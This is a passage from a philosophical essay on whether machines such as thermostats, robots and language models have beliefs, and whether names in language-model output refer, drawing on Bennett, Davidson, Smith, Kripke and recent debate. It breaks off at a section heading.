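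In *The generality of particular thought*, Dickie argues that Evans's version is too strong and defends a weaker one. On the weaker version, a thinker who can think that a is F must be able to think a reasonable range of other things about a, and to think of a reasonable range of other things that they are F.

A simple thermostat fails even the weaker condition, because it can't register anything about its boiler except what makes it switch. SmartCredit does little better, since the only thing it can represent about Lucie is how risky she is. A language model can combine almost any name with almost any predicate in a sentence, including combinations absent from its training text. Experiments are needed to tell whether its activations have separate parts for the individual and the property. But the constraint doesn't determine which object a component concerns. In the cellar with three boilers,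 we could combine every name with every predicate, and all six assignments of names to boilers would still be possible.

### Brandom's parrot

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom treats inference as central to having concepts. Suppose a parrot has learned to say "that's red" when something red is in front of it, as reliably as a person would. Brandom thinks only the person is applying the concept of red. The person knows that something red is coloured and isn't green, that a scarlet thing is red, and that bad lighting is a reason to take the claim back. In Brandom's terms, making a claim commits you to what follows from it, and other people can ask what entitles you to make it.

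Names have a role in inference too. If the man in the brown hat is Ortcutt, and the man in the brown hat is a spy, then Ortcutt is a spy. Names and other singular terms are expressions that we can replace in this way in both directions, whereas inferences between predicates may go in only one, as from "she is running" to "she is moving". Brandom uses this to explain why, when we say that Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, we and not Ralph are responsible for replacing "the man in the brown hat" with "Ortcutt".

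It is hard to say how many inferences a thinker has to know. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to theories of this kind that no two people draw all the same inferences, so if every inference counts, no two people share a concept. If only some count, we need to know which. (Burge would add that a strict answer excludes animals and infants.)

Unlike the parrot, a language model without sensors can draw many conclusions from "that is red" but has never detected anything red. Brandom does not think inference is enough in such cases, because mastering "red" also includes responding to red things. The permutation argument also supports this view, since reinterpreting names and predicates together leaves every inference as good as it was. A model that also receives pictures from a camera would have both abilities, provided that what it detects affects what it infers and not just what it says.

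### Davidson on mistakes and shared causes

Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, makes the stronger claim that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of a belief. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, and am surprised to find the pocket empty. According to Davidson, surprise requires me to notice the contrast between what I believed and what I now believe, so I need to understand that a belief can be mistaken. He thinks this understanding requires language, through which we learn that others may see things differently.

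The argument shows at most that anyone who can be surprised in this sense has the concept of a belief. A dog that finds its bowl empty may look again and then try the kitchen, without thinking that its earlier belief was false. Davidson admits that he has no proof that language is necessary, and offers an analogy. Someone bolted to the ground could tell in which direction an object lay, but to work out how far away it was, they would have to look from a second position and see where the two lines crossed. Two creatures that respond to the same thing and to each other provide two such lines.

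Triangulation is a proposed answer to the depth problem. As *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains, Davidson held that our most basic beliefs are about whatever causes them, and that triangulation determines which of the many causes this is. Suppose two robots are on opposite sides of a cup. Each receives different light, images and sensor signals, and sees a different side of the cup, but the cup is a cause they share. The lamp above the table is also a shared cause, but triangulation rules it out if the robots respond in the same way when the lamp is off and the sun is shining. Triangulation does not rule out the momentary stage of the cup, so it does little to solve Quine's puzzle about rabbits.

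One robot could get the same result by moving round the table, much as in Burge's account of constancy, so it's not obvious why two creatures are needed. Davidson replies that a second creature makes it possible to identify mistakes. If a monkey reacts to a lion in poor light as it usually reacts to a gazelle, nothing in its own reaction marks this as an error, but a second monkey that runs away provides a standard to compare it with. However, the second monkey may be the one that is wrong. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* asks whether adding a second individual solves the problem at all, if a solitary one can't have thoughts with content.

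Davidson declined to say whether origin alone kept computers from being rational. On his account, the kind of exchange a system takes part in matters more. A person and a kitchen robot can both look at a mug, and the person can correct the robot by saying "no, the other one". A chatbot without sensors discusses mistakes fluently, but it and its user seldom respond to the same object, apart from the text.

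### Inference without rules

A language model learns to draw inferences in training and isn't programmed with rules of logic, but this doesn't seem to be a reason to deny that it infers anything. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds the premise that if the others are true, the conclusion follows. The tortoise then demands another premise linking all of these to the conclusion, and so on forever. At some point a thinker has to move from premises to conclusion without consulting a rule, and children do so long before anyone teaches them logic.

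We should ask whether the system reaches its conclusion because of the premises. Suppose a model reads that the plumber is the man in the brown hat and that the man in the brown hat took the key, and it concludes that the plumber took the key. It might have guessed this because plumbers in stories often have keys. To check, we can change "plumber" to "dentist", or say that the man in the brown hat left the key where it was. If the conclusion changes accordingly over many such cases, that is good evidence that the model bases it on the premises.

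On Dickie's account, justifying such a conclusion requires something that guides the system. In *A Lemma from Nowhere* she describes guidance by a need as having three parts: the system represents a goal, checks how far it is from the goal, and adjusts its behaviour to close the gap. Training a language model is a little like this, since it narrows the gap between the model's predictions and the actual text. But the goal is to predict text rather than to represent anybody accurately, the training algorithm does the checking rather than the model, and the checking normally stops when training does. A robot that has to find the right mug and looks again when it fails comes closer to this kind of guidance, especially if Heck is right that the need to represent things grows out of more practical needs.

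It is also unclear which situations a machine would be irrational to ignore. If a bank's credit model fails to allow for merged records, we blame the developers. We could instead say that a system's conclusions are justified in a thin sense if its method reliably gets an object right in the conditions people built or trained it for. This is roughly what remains of Dickie's principle after Openshaw's example of Halle. In this sense, SmartCredit's score for Lucie can be justified when all her records are her own, even though SmartCredit has no reasons it could give or defend.

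The thin sense may be enough to determine whom a state is about, but it is not enough for belief, because a thermometer has it too. Of the three stronger demands, Brandom's seems the most useful for belief. It distinguishes SmartCredit, which can only produce a number, from a language model that draws varied conclusions from Lucie's file, and it doesn't require either system to have a concept of belief.

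## Whether a believer must investigate and correct itself

A language model can draw many conclusions from Lucie's file without checking that the records are hers. A careful clerk who learned that the bank had two customers called Lucie would check the file, and would withdraw her conclusions if it mixed the two customers' records. Jonathan Bennett and Brian Cantwell Smith both thought that something like this readiness to check and correct separates believers from other systems. Bennett was thinking mainly of animals, and Smith of computers.

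### Bennett on goals and registration

An amoeba oozes north, away from a drop of acid in its saucer. Why doesn't this show that it thinks there is acid to the south? Bennett (1986), in *Preface of second edition of Rationality*, recalls that this question stumped him in 1963. The answer he had reached by *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976) starts from goals. He calls an animal A/G if its situation and its constitution are such that, if it soon does A, it will shortly afterwards be G. A squirrel under a nut tree, for example, is climb/fed. Bennett then describes an animal with the goal G roughly as follows:

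For any action A within its power, whenever the animal registers that it is A/G, it does A.

Saying that the squirrel registers that climbing would get it fed means that it has this information in a form that, given its goal, makes it climb. We find this out by watching what it does in different surroundings, without needing to look inside its head.

A thermostat seems to fit the same pattern, since it does what will bring the room to the right temperature. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, thinks this description is instructive but false. If the target is 68 degrees, everything the thermostat does follows from its switch closing at 66 and opening at 70, which one simple mechanism explains. He thinks we should attribute beliefs and goals only when doing so unifies cases that no single mechanical description covers. Dennett's thermostat with an eye and an ear comes closer to meeting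 this condition, because it can take very different signals as evidence that the room is cold.

In *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett (1991) applies the idea to alarm calls. Suppose an animal calls out whenever a black patch covers at least 1 per cent of a clear sky. This could be a reflex. But suppose it also calls in response to dozens of other sights, sounds and smells. If we look for one stimulus behind them all, such as a faint smell, and don't find it, the occasions may have nothing in common except that each gives the animal evidence of a predator. Bennett thinks this entitles us to say the animal thinks a predator is nearby.

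Davidson took this to mean that an animal could lose its thoughts when we discovered how its brain worked. Bennett replied that it matters whether a single mechanism exists, not whether we know about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still want to catch them. Bennett agreed that one kind of movement is enough if many kinds of clue can prompt it, but he would not attribute thoughts to a chameleon whose tongue simply responds to one kind of stimulus.

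### What belief adds

Ants remove dead nest-mates from the nest. As Chappell (2005) explains in *What Behaviour is About*, they are responding to oleic acid, a chemical produced by decay, and they will also remove scraps of paper or live ants if somebody puts the acid on them. The ants have no way of noticing the mistake, however much a live one struggles. Their state is a clear case of causal registration, but by Bennett's standard they don't even register that there is a corpse, because the acid explains everything they do.

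We can imagine more sophisticated ants that register in Bennett's sense without believing. They also respond to stillness, dryness and a lack of reaction to touch, so the only thing the occasions for their response have in common is evidence of a corpse. But their responses are innate and never change. If an experimenter daubs live ants with acid every day for a year, the other ants will go on removing them.

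These ants are not educable in Bennett's sense, because they do not change a response when it fails. Chappell, drawing on Colin Allen and Marc Hauser, imagines ants that become suspicious of the acid after such a trick and look for other signs of death. Bennett also adds inquisitiveness, the tendency to seek information one lacks. An ant could be educable without being inquisitive if it learned from its mistakes but never prodded a body to check whether it was dead before removing it.

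Some real insects are more flexible. In an experiment described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, honeybees learned to fly down whichever corridor had the same colour as the entrance. When the experimenters used smells instead of colours, the bees chose the corridor that smelled like the entrance. The bees had learned a general rule rather than anything about one particular flower.

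In *Thoughtful Brutes* (1988), Bennett called his account of how we get from behaviour to belief "incomplete, and partly wrong". Ackerman (1978) notes, in the critical notice *Jonathan Bennett Linguistic Behaviour*, that Bennett included educability because it helps to give the notion of belief a basis in behaviour. This is a good reason to look for educability when asking whether an animal has beliefs, but it doesn't show that beliefs require educability.

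### Smith on reckoning and judgment

Smith set a much higher standard in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In one of his examples, which Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* quotes, a computer is told to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it does, a trickster swaps the stick for another, so the file goes onto the wrong one. Smith sees a further problem, which is that the computer can't distinguish the particular stick from whatever is in the slot. In the terms used for Ralph and the spies, it has something like a general belief where its user has a singular one.

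We could easily program the computer to store the stick's serial number and stop if the number had changed. Smith could answer that the program now tracks whichever stick has that number, and that the trickster could copy the number too. But a perfect copy would also fool a person. The difference Smith needs appears when somebody reveals the trick. The person accepts that her file is on the wrong stick, although everything looked right, and goes to find the right one. Smith calls this deferring to the object, which means giving up a representation when it disagrees with the world.

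Smith calls calculation without this kind of answerability "reckoning". A reckoning system handles representations that we can interpret as being about the world, but it can't hold them accountable to the world. It lacks "judgment", which includes taking objects to be objects and knowing the difference between appearance and reality. According to Elliott Hauser's review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith applied this distinction to the history of AI. In older programs, people supplied the categories by hand, and such a program might suggest boiling a kidney to treat an infection. Neural networks find subtler patterns in large amounts of data. Smith thought this was a great improvement, but he still considered the networks of 2019 reckoning systems.

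Smith also took up a demand from the philosopher John Haugeland, who complained that computers "don't give a damn". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and friend of Smith's, quotes his version in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. To register an object as an object, a system must be able to get it right or wrong, and the difference must matter to the system. Smith added that the system must take itself to be a knower. Bennett's squirrel needs far less to register that climbing would get it fed.

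Smith combines several demands, and Drossbucket finds it hard to tell which describe a mechanism and which sketch something for a future theory to explain. Judgment sometimes includes wisdom and even virtue, and Smith described it as the standard to which human thinking should aspire. That can't be a minimum requirement for belief, since foolish and careless people have beliefs too. A better candidate is the more modest demand that a believer be ready to give up a representation when its object turns out to be different from how it was represented, though even this could mean three different things.

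### Three claims about investigation

- Investigation is evidence that a system has beliefs.
- Being disposed to investigate is part of what it is to have beliefs.
- Investigation settles which object a belief is about.

We can test these claims on two people and a program. A stroke has left Nora awake but unable to move or speak. She heard a nurse reading aloud yesterday and believes the nurse is Irish. Sam believes that Pete, who once repaired his boiler, has moved to Spain. He could check, but he will never bother.

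The program controls the kitchen robot with two mugs that look alike. Suppose that the mugs have numbers on their bases, that reading a number takes 20 seconds, and that bringing the wrong mug wastes 60. The robot sees a mug and is 71 per cent sure which one it is. Going ahead will waste 0.29 × 60 seconds on average, or about 17, so it doesn't read the number. This rests on an assumption that the mugs typically move about 10 cm. After three complaints, the robot works out that the mugs had actually moved 90, 110 and 100 cm, and it changes its estimate to:

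√((90² + 110² + 100²) / 3) ≈ 100 cm

The program is now only about 50 per cent sure when it sees a mug in the same place. Going ahead without checking would waste 30 seconds on average, so it turns the mug over. The program can therefore learn and investigate in a modest way.

The first claim is true, but investigation is better evidence when we know what else could explain it. Peter Marler's group found that a cockerel that sees a predator is most likely to give an alarm call if there is a female of its species in the next cage, and very unlikely to if the cage is empty. Marler told Bennett that the bird could see both the predator and its neighbour, so the call might be an innate response to the two sights together rather than an attempt to warn her. Bennett wanted to know what the cockerel would do if it had only indirect evidence about who was next door, and whether experience could change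 what it took as evidence.

To look for beliefs about an individual, we need to test what an animal does when that individual is absent. Chappell reports that Allen and Hauser suggest testing whether an animal that has recognised another as dead changes its response to signals from it. For example, if a vervet monkey has seen that her infant is dead, a recording of its distress call should no longer affect her in the same way. Bennett argued in *Rationality* (1964) that creatures without language couldn't have beliefs about the past. He withdrew the argument in 1976, but ten years later thought he had done so too hastily.

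Nora and Sam investigate nothing, but this is hardly evidence that they believe nothing, because we have other reasons to credit them with beliefs, such as what we know about people. The robot does investigate, but we know the short calculation that makes it do so. Bennett's condition doesn't rule out the robot as easily as the thermostat, because poor light, a moved shelf and a second mug can all make the robot less sure. These occasions are alike in leaving it with weak evidence about which mug it is seeing.

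**Part of what belief is.** Nora is a problem for the second claim if investigating means acting. But she may still wonder about the nurse, listen for her voice, and change her mind if she hears somebody say that the nurse is Scottish. So a defender of the claim should require a disposition to change one's mind, which paralysis can leave intact, rather than outward behaviour. Sam has this disposition too, since he would give up his belief if he met Pete in the street. But he isn't inquisitive about Pete, so if inquisitiveness were part of every belief, he wouldn't have this one, which seems wrong.

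Educability isn't part of every belief either. Some people hold on to a belief whatever anyone shows them, and we call them stubborn without concluding that they don't believe it. It is more plausible that a believer must be able to correct some of its beliefs. A creature that never corrected anything would be like the imaginary ants, and it would be hard to say what its beliefs added to its reflexes. But learning from mistakes is not enough for belief, since the robot does that and few people would say that this alone gives it beliefs.

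The third claim seems to me the weakest, because we usually learn from investigation which object a belief was already about.

 

If Nora learns from the rota that yesterday's reader was Siobhan, she finds out whom she was thinking about, but her belief was about Siobhan all along because she heard Siobhan. If two nurses with similar voices had been on duty, Nora might never find out which of them had read to her, but there would still be a fact about it. Sam's belief is about Pete even though Sam will never look into it. When the robot turns over the mug, it learns from the number on the base which mug the light was already coming from.

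Investigation can still affect what later beliefs are about. If the robot has entered facts about both mugs under MUG-1, reading the numbers lets it move the misplaced entries, so that the record has one source again. Dickie's principle, which ties what a belief is about to how the thinker justifies it, also gives a larger role to methods of finding out. But a method for finding out about the right mug need not be in use, and a robot that has stopped looking can still have a record of one mug.

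Investigation also cannot show that a belief is about a cat rather than the cat's undetached parts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson doubted that we could say a dog's belief was about a cat, and not about a cat's surface or its undetached parts, unless the dog had a great many general beliefs about cats. A dog that runs round the tree and sniffs has done something to rule out the surface, but wherever it finds the cat it also finds the parts. Davidson also argued that we have no principled way to say whether a dog thinks of the cat as a cat or as a small furry object. David Armstrong replied that when we say a dog believes the cat is up the tree, we only mean to pick out what the belief is about, not how the dog thinks of it. But his reply assumes that we can already say what the belief is about, which Davidson's point about surfaces and parts puts in doubt.

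Chappell's suspicious ants raise a similar question about properties. If they check for other signs before removing a body, they might be checking for death, decay, a risk to hygiene or mere stillness. Further experiments could distinguish some of these possibilities, but Bennett didn't expect behaviour to settle everything. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990), he agreed with Dennett that what animals think would be significantly indeterminate. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he explained that one can reject Quine's doubts about the meaning of sentences and still hold that thoughts are not very determinate.

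### An agent that searches and retracts

Suppose a user asks an AI agent where a mathematician studied. The agent answers "Oxford", searches the web, and finds a page that gives the same answer but a date of birth twenty years too early. It re-reads the page, notices that the page describes a different mathematician with the same name, searches again, withdraws its answer, and saves a note that two mathematicians have this name.

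The agent does better on Bennett's conditions than any thermostat. A wrong date, a photograph, a broken link or a complaint from the user could each have prompted another search, and these have little in common except that they cast doubt on the answer. Bennett's method also requires some independent evidence of what a creature wants, since otherwise we can explain any action by inventing a suitable belief and desire. For example, we could say that an animal climbed a tree because it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire at the top. With animals, Bennett relies on their desires changing slowly or for visible reasons. An agent's goals may change with every conversation, but we can often read the instructions that changed them.

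Whether the agent is educable depends on what we count as part of it. The correction affects its behavior for the rest of the conversation, because the new page is now part of its input, but the language model's weights stay the same. If somebody deletes the note, the agent may make the same mistake next week. If the note counts as part of the agent, the agent has learned something about this mathematician, much as a forgetful person learns by keeping a diary.

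It is harder to tell whether the agent is inquisitive. It may search because it was instructed to, or because its developers rewarded searching in training. To test this better, we could leave out the instruction, let one website prove unreliable, and see whether the agent starts checking that site against others. We should also ask the agent "Are you sure?" when its answer is correct. If it withdraws right and wrong answers equally often, it is responding to the question rather than to the facts, much as the ants respond to the acid.

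Bennett had long accepted the rule that we should prefer the explanation that credits an animal with less. By 1991 he thought the rule was at best good advice for a planet where most minds happen to be simple, and that further behaviour should decide between explanations that make different predictions. Nobody knows whether the rule is good advice for language models, so it is better to test the competing explanations than to presume that the simpler one is right.

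A defender of Smith could grant that the agent passes all of these tests and still say that something is missing. Mitchell thinks Smith's 2019 verdict is still true. Language models, she says, receive the world "on a silver platter" as text written by people, who have already done the work of finding objects in the world. Chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires, but in her view they have none, because they have no self for which anything is at stake.

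Part of this objection is that when the agent retracts its answer, it prefers one text to another and cannot compare either with the mathematician. But a historian who corrects a claim about Caesar is in the same position. Smith can fairly demand that the agent treat every text, including the one it now prefers, as possibly wrong about the mathematician. It would fail to do this if it stopped as soon as two pages agreed and ignored signs that one had copied the other. If it looked for an independent source, it would be doing what we expect of the historian.

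The other part concerns caring, which we could understand as a pattern of behaviour in which the agent keeps looking when an easy answer would satisfy the user, and reports mistakes that nobody else would have noticed. Agents could show this pattern to different degrees, and we could measure it. If Smith and Haugeland mean something more, such as having a life that can go well or badly, they need a further argument that belief depends on it. Sam doesn't care whether Pete is in Spain, though a defender could reply that Sam cares about other things, while an agent cares about nothing. That reply may be right about the agent, but it makes caring a condition for being a believer at all, and it doesn't help us decide which mathematician the agent's note is about.

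## Whether names used by language models refer to the people they name

The agent that saved a note about a mathematician is connected to her only through text in which people used her name. It is easier to ask whether the name refers to her when a language model writes it than whether the model has beliefs about her, so it helps to start with the question about names.

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held, roughly, that a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it. Saul Kripke rejected this view in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, divides Kripke's alternative into two parts:

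1. A first naming fixes what the name refers to. Somebody points to the thing, as parents do with a baby, or picks it out by a description.
2. People then pass the name on. Those who hear it can use it for the same thing, provided that they intend, when they learn it, to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from.

In the second part, the learner's use of the name inherits its reference from earlier uses. Kripke's example is somebody who has heard that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist but could hardly tell him from Murray Gell-Mann. This person still refers to Feynman, because a chain of speakers leads back to Feynman. The learner must also intend to use the name for the same thing as earlier speakers, or the chain breaks. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, my "Napoleon" does not refer to the emperor.

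### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a logic student, Luke, who first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano in a one-sentence article reporting that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this news to a friend. The text is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. But if "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and the text would be true.

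Luke could refer to Peano even if he were wrong about what Peano's contemporaries called him. Following Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that everyone who knew Peano and Gödel called both men "Georg Kreisel", and that only later generations named them "Peano" and "Gödel". In that case, all Luke would know about Peano is trivial, such as that people now call him "Peano".

Suppose that some ants, wandering across the sand, happen to trace the sentence Luke wrote. Their trail means nothing, although a passer-by could read it as English. If a language model learns from the same article as Luke and writes the same sentence, many people would say its "Peano" is like the ants' rather than Luke's, because the model receives only strings of symbols, and the symbols do not determine what they stand for. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared a model to a clever octopus that eavesdrops on people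 on land. They think the octopus might learn to imitate talk about coconuts but would not know what "coconut" means.

Mandelkern and Linzen agree that bare symbols don't determine reference. But the model's training text is more than bare symbols, because the people who wrote it used "Peano" to refer to Peano. Luke also had only other people's use of the name to go on. So if the right kind of history connects the model's "Peano" to Peano, the word refers to him, even if the model can do little or nothing to identify him.

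Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that the history behind a model's use of a name is of the right kind. Luke belongs to a community that uses the name. It is less clear that a model does, though it takes part in conversations in a fairly ordinary way. If belonging requires intending to use words as others do, the intention must be implicit, since children refer to people without having any views about reference. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have such intentions. They also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and has learned English through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. We would surely allow that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy also types "Get me out of here!", and nobody doubts that he means it, so a sceptic could accept that Izzy refers to Peano and still deny that the model does.

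What a word refers to can differ from what its speaker refers to. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, gives the example of a neighbour who points out a wolfhound and says, "That deerhound is beautiful." She refers to the wolfhound, although "deerhound" refers to another breed. Since the two kinds of reference can differ, "Peano" in a model's output might refer to Peano even if the model itself refers to nobody.

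### Training in place of an intention

Koch tries to answer the question that Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. He assumes that models have no mental states at all, since this makes his task harder. He then asks what the intention in Kripke's account is for. We mostly use names automatically, so we can't need a fresh intention each time; it is enough that we don't decide to use the name differently. Something has to connect our use to earlier uses only when we learn the name. In people, an intention makes this connection. In a model, Koch thinks, training does. The argument goes like this:

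1. The names in the training text refer to particular people.
2. A learner inherits a name's reference if something ensures that the learner's use continues the earlier use, and the learner does not later intend to use the name differently.
3. Training ensures this continuity, and a system without intentions cannot intend to use the name differently.
4. So the names in the model's output refer to the same people as in the training text.

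In reply, Green doubts the third step, where Koch wrote that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. A model represents words as lists of numbers based on statistics, and people do not appear to learn words that way. The texts also record people describing a beach ball as red, or apologising, and a model without senses cannot see a ball.

In Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, the answer is that people and models can continue the same practice by very different means. Somebody who could not apologise or give warnings could still refer to people by name. This seems right, but the third step is still too strong. A user can tell a chatbot that Napoleon is her aardvark, and the chatbot will then write about Napoleon's diet of ants. Koch allows that a chatbot may pick up a name from a user for the length of a conversation, so he could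 say that this "Napoleon" descends from the user's naming. But then training alone doesn't determine which chain a name continues. The conversation matters too. (A name that the model has made up may continue no chain at all, which raises a separate question.)

Green prefers to rely on what J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a language with a grammar. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means, and his word "mbwa" still refers to dogs as long as he is sensitive to which part is the noun and which the verb. Dust that settled in the shape of the same letters would not form words, because grammar had no part in producing them. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings. This account has the advantage of covering words such as "every" and "if", which nobody introduced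 by naming something.

Koch objects that phatic acts need intentions too. A fluent speaker who coughs and happens to make the sound "go" has not said "go". He also objects that grammar cannot determine whom a name refers to. If he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and, unknown to him, somebody really has it, he hasn't referred to that person, even if his grammar is perfect. The second objection is stronger. Green could say that the model's "Peano" is the ordinary name "Peano", whereas Koch's invention only sounds like an existing name. But the model's word is presumably the ordinary name because of where the model got it, rather than because of its grammar.

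### What a word's history leaves open

Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history does not in general explain its reference. He starts from the idea that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a difference between them. For example, John has paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and José and Maryan don't. John's untreated syphilis explains why he has the disease and they don't, because they never had untreated syphilis.

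Suppose that the liquid in the rivers of Putnam's Twin Earth is not H2O but a lookalike, XYZ. History provides a good explanation of why our word "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ, because only H2O played any part in how we came to use the word. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was present every time H2O was. One could add that we defer to chemists, who reserve "water" for pure H2O. Ostertag replies that chemists use the word more or less strictly depending on the experiment. Something must determine which of their uses we defer to, and it is hard to see how history alone could do that.

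Names raise the familiar problem of parts and stages, since Peano's face was there too whenever his parents used his name in front of him. The problem arises for Luke as much as for the model, but he doesn't have to solve it, because the people who introduced the name presumably settled that it stood for the whole man, and he inherits that reference. If a model can inherit reference at all, it seems to inherit this as well.

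Ostertag's other point, that Kripke made intention part of how people pass names on, is a more serious objection to the claim that models' names refer. Ostertag grants that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions or if reference doesn't need them, but he doubts that either is true.

### Bats in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that reference requires intentions of a kind that models cannot have. In their main example, Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and thinks she is talking about it. But what she said seems to be false, which suggests that "bat" meant the animal because she meant the animal.

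They think the point applies to every word, because any string of marks could mean anything in some possible language. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but only footwear in Canada, and the speaker's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. The intention can be implicit. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the sports equipment, and that her concept of the animal led her to speak.

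According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, nothing in a model corresponds to this. A model splits text into tokens that need not be words, the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and training rewards it only for predicting the next token. It encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about, and it has one encoding of "Muhammad", a name that millions of people share. If the name refers to the main source of that encoding, it may refer to nobody in particular, or to a famous boxer even when the model is telling a different Muhammad his credit score.

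The claim about encoding is true only of the list of numbers the model starts with, before its layers take account of the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on the model BERT in which the lists its layers produced for an ambiguous word fell into separate groups, one for each sense. So a model may well have something that plays the same role as Sita's two concepts. Splitting words into tokens doesn't seem to be a problem either. If I take down an unfamiliar surname over the phone, letter by letter, I have still learned the name.

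Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument. If another community's sentences looked like ours and followed one another in the same patterns, but meant different things, a model trained on their text would end up with the same weights as a model trained on ours and write the same sentences. So its weights do not depend on what the words mean. But Kripke and Putnam could accept this. People on Earth and Twin Earth may be internally alike and still refer to different liquids, because different liquids figure in the histories of their words. The two models would also have different histories.

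Ambiguity is still a problem when neither a name's history nor the surrounding text settles which of two people it refers to. Green considers "Aristotle", which in the training text may refer to the philosopher or to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. If a model's sentence mentions the doctrine of the four causes, it is about the philosopher, and if it mentions Jackie Onassis, it is about the magnate. Otherwise there may be no fact about which man it refers to. When a speaker's intention conflicts with the context, we go by the intention. If a model has no intentions, this conflict can't arise, and the context is usually enough to settle the reference. Some of the model's sentences will lack determinate content, but this is far from making all its output meaningless.

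Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model's output seems meaningful because we pretend that a competent speaker wrote it, much as we might with the ants' trail. This leaves out that a trail in the sand could give Peano's birthplace correctly only by coincidence, whereas a model's sentence that does so is probably correct because people who knew the birthplace wrote it down. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, even though the copier intends nothing, because it preserves what she wrote. Models change their sources far more than a copier does, but this does not show that the names lose their reference, since a new sentence can contain an old name.

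### Whether words refer at all

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy argue that the debate starts from a mistake. As internalists, they hold that meaning comes from the concepts and other mental resources of language users, not from links between words and things. On this view, people rather than words refer to things. Luke's text and the ants' trail contain exactly the same marks, but we interpret them differently because we suspect that somebody meant something by Luke's.

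They add that chains of use can explain the reference of names and perhaps words such as "water", but not much else. It is hard to say what a chain for "democracy" would lead back to, or where "here" is when a model writes it. This is a good reason not to generalise from names to other words, but it does not weaken the case for names.

Baggio and Murphy also see a problem with denying all connection between a model's words and the world. Suppose a model writes a biography of Peano that says he taught in Bologna, which he didn't. If the model's "Peano" had nothing to do with Peano, we could call this false only under an interpretation that readers supplied. They suggest that the text is about whatever it would have been about if a person had written it. But that depends on which person we imagine, because someone with a neighbour called Peano might write the same sentence about the neighbour.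 To pick the right person, we need to know where the model's "Peano" came from, so the proposal still depends on the name's history.

### Designers' purposes

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, thinks that a model's sentences can be true or false but that Koch is wrong about why. On Wheeler's account, training uses people's posts only as data about which words tend to follow which, just as someone counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books can ignore what the books mean. Wheeler supports this account partly with ChatGPT's descriptions of itself, which are weak evidence, but his main point doesn't depend on them.

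Wheeler holds that the output has meaning because designers built the system to produce true sentences in answer to questions. A thermostat has no intentions, but when its display gives the temperature as 70.3 degrees, the display is correct or incorrect because somebody designed it to be correct. In another example, Wheeler and his son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account, and their bank sends it a message for "Samuel". The name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank had either in mind. On this account, an accidental duplicate of ChatGPT that had never been trained on anyone's writing would produce no truths, however good its sentences looked.

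The designers' purpose helps to explain why a chatbot's output can be true or false, but not whom it is about. The bank's message is about the father, for example, because he filled in a form. The designers don't know most of the people a chatbot names, and the closest thing to a form is the text that other people wrote about them. Wheeler also suggests that a model treats names more or less as descriptions, which raises the same problem as the Luke case. On that view, if nearly all the training text credited Peano with Gödel's proof, the model's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and its statement that Peano found the proof would be true.

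### People who introduce a name and people who only use it

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) uses a theory in which a name's reference depends on its history but not on speakers' intentions. The theory comes from Gareth Evans, who thought Kripke's chains of communication too simple because a name's reference can change without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island through a misunderstanding.

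Evans proposed that a community maintains a practice of using each name and a body of information about the name's bearer. Some people, the producers, know the bearer, can recognise him, and add new information. Others, the consumers, rely on the information already in circulation. All of us are now consumers of the name "Aristotle", yet we use it in the fullest sense.

Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of names too. They have taken in the information that goes with a name, as they show when they answer questions about Aristotle and rephrase or expand on their answers. But they are never producers, because they do not meet the people they write about. So the sceptics are right that an important part of using names is missing, but wrong to conclude that the names don't refer. The claim that models are never producers suits a model that processes only text. An agent with a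 camera that met a mathematician and could recognise her again might become a producer of her name.

Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this requirement because Evans needed it mainly to deal with names that several people share. Grindrod also mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what follows an utterance can help to settle whom it was about. Of the optimistic accounts, Grindrod's is the most convincing. It doesn't require a model to use words just as we do, and it explains why a model's "Peano" refers to Peano even when the model confuses him with Gödel.

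### True sentences without beliefs

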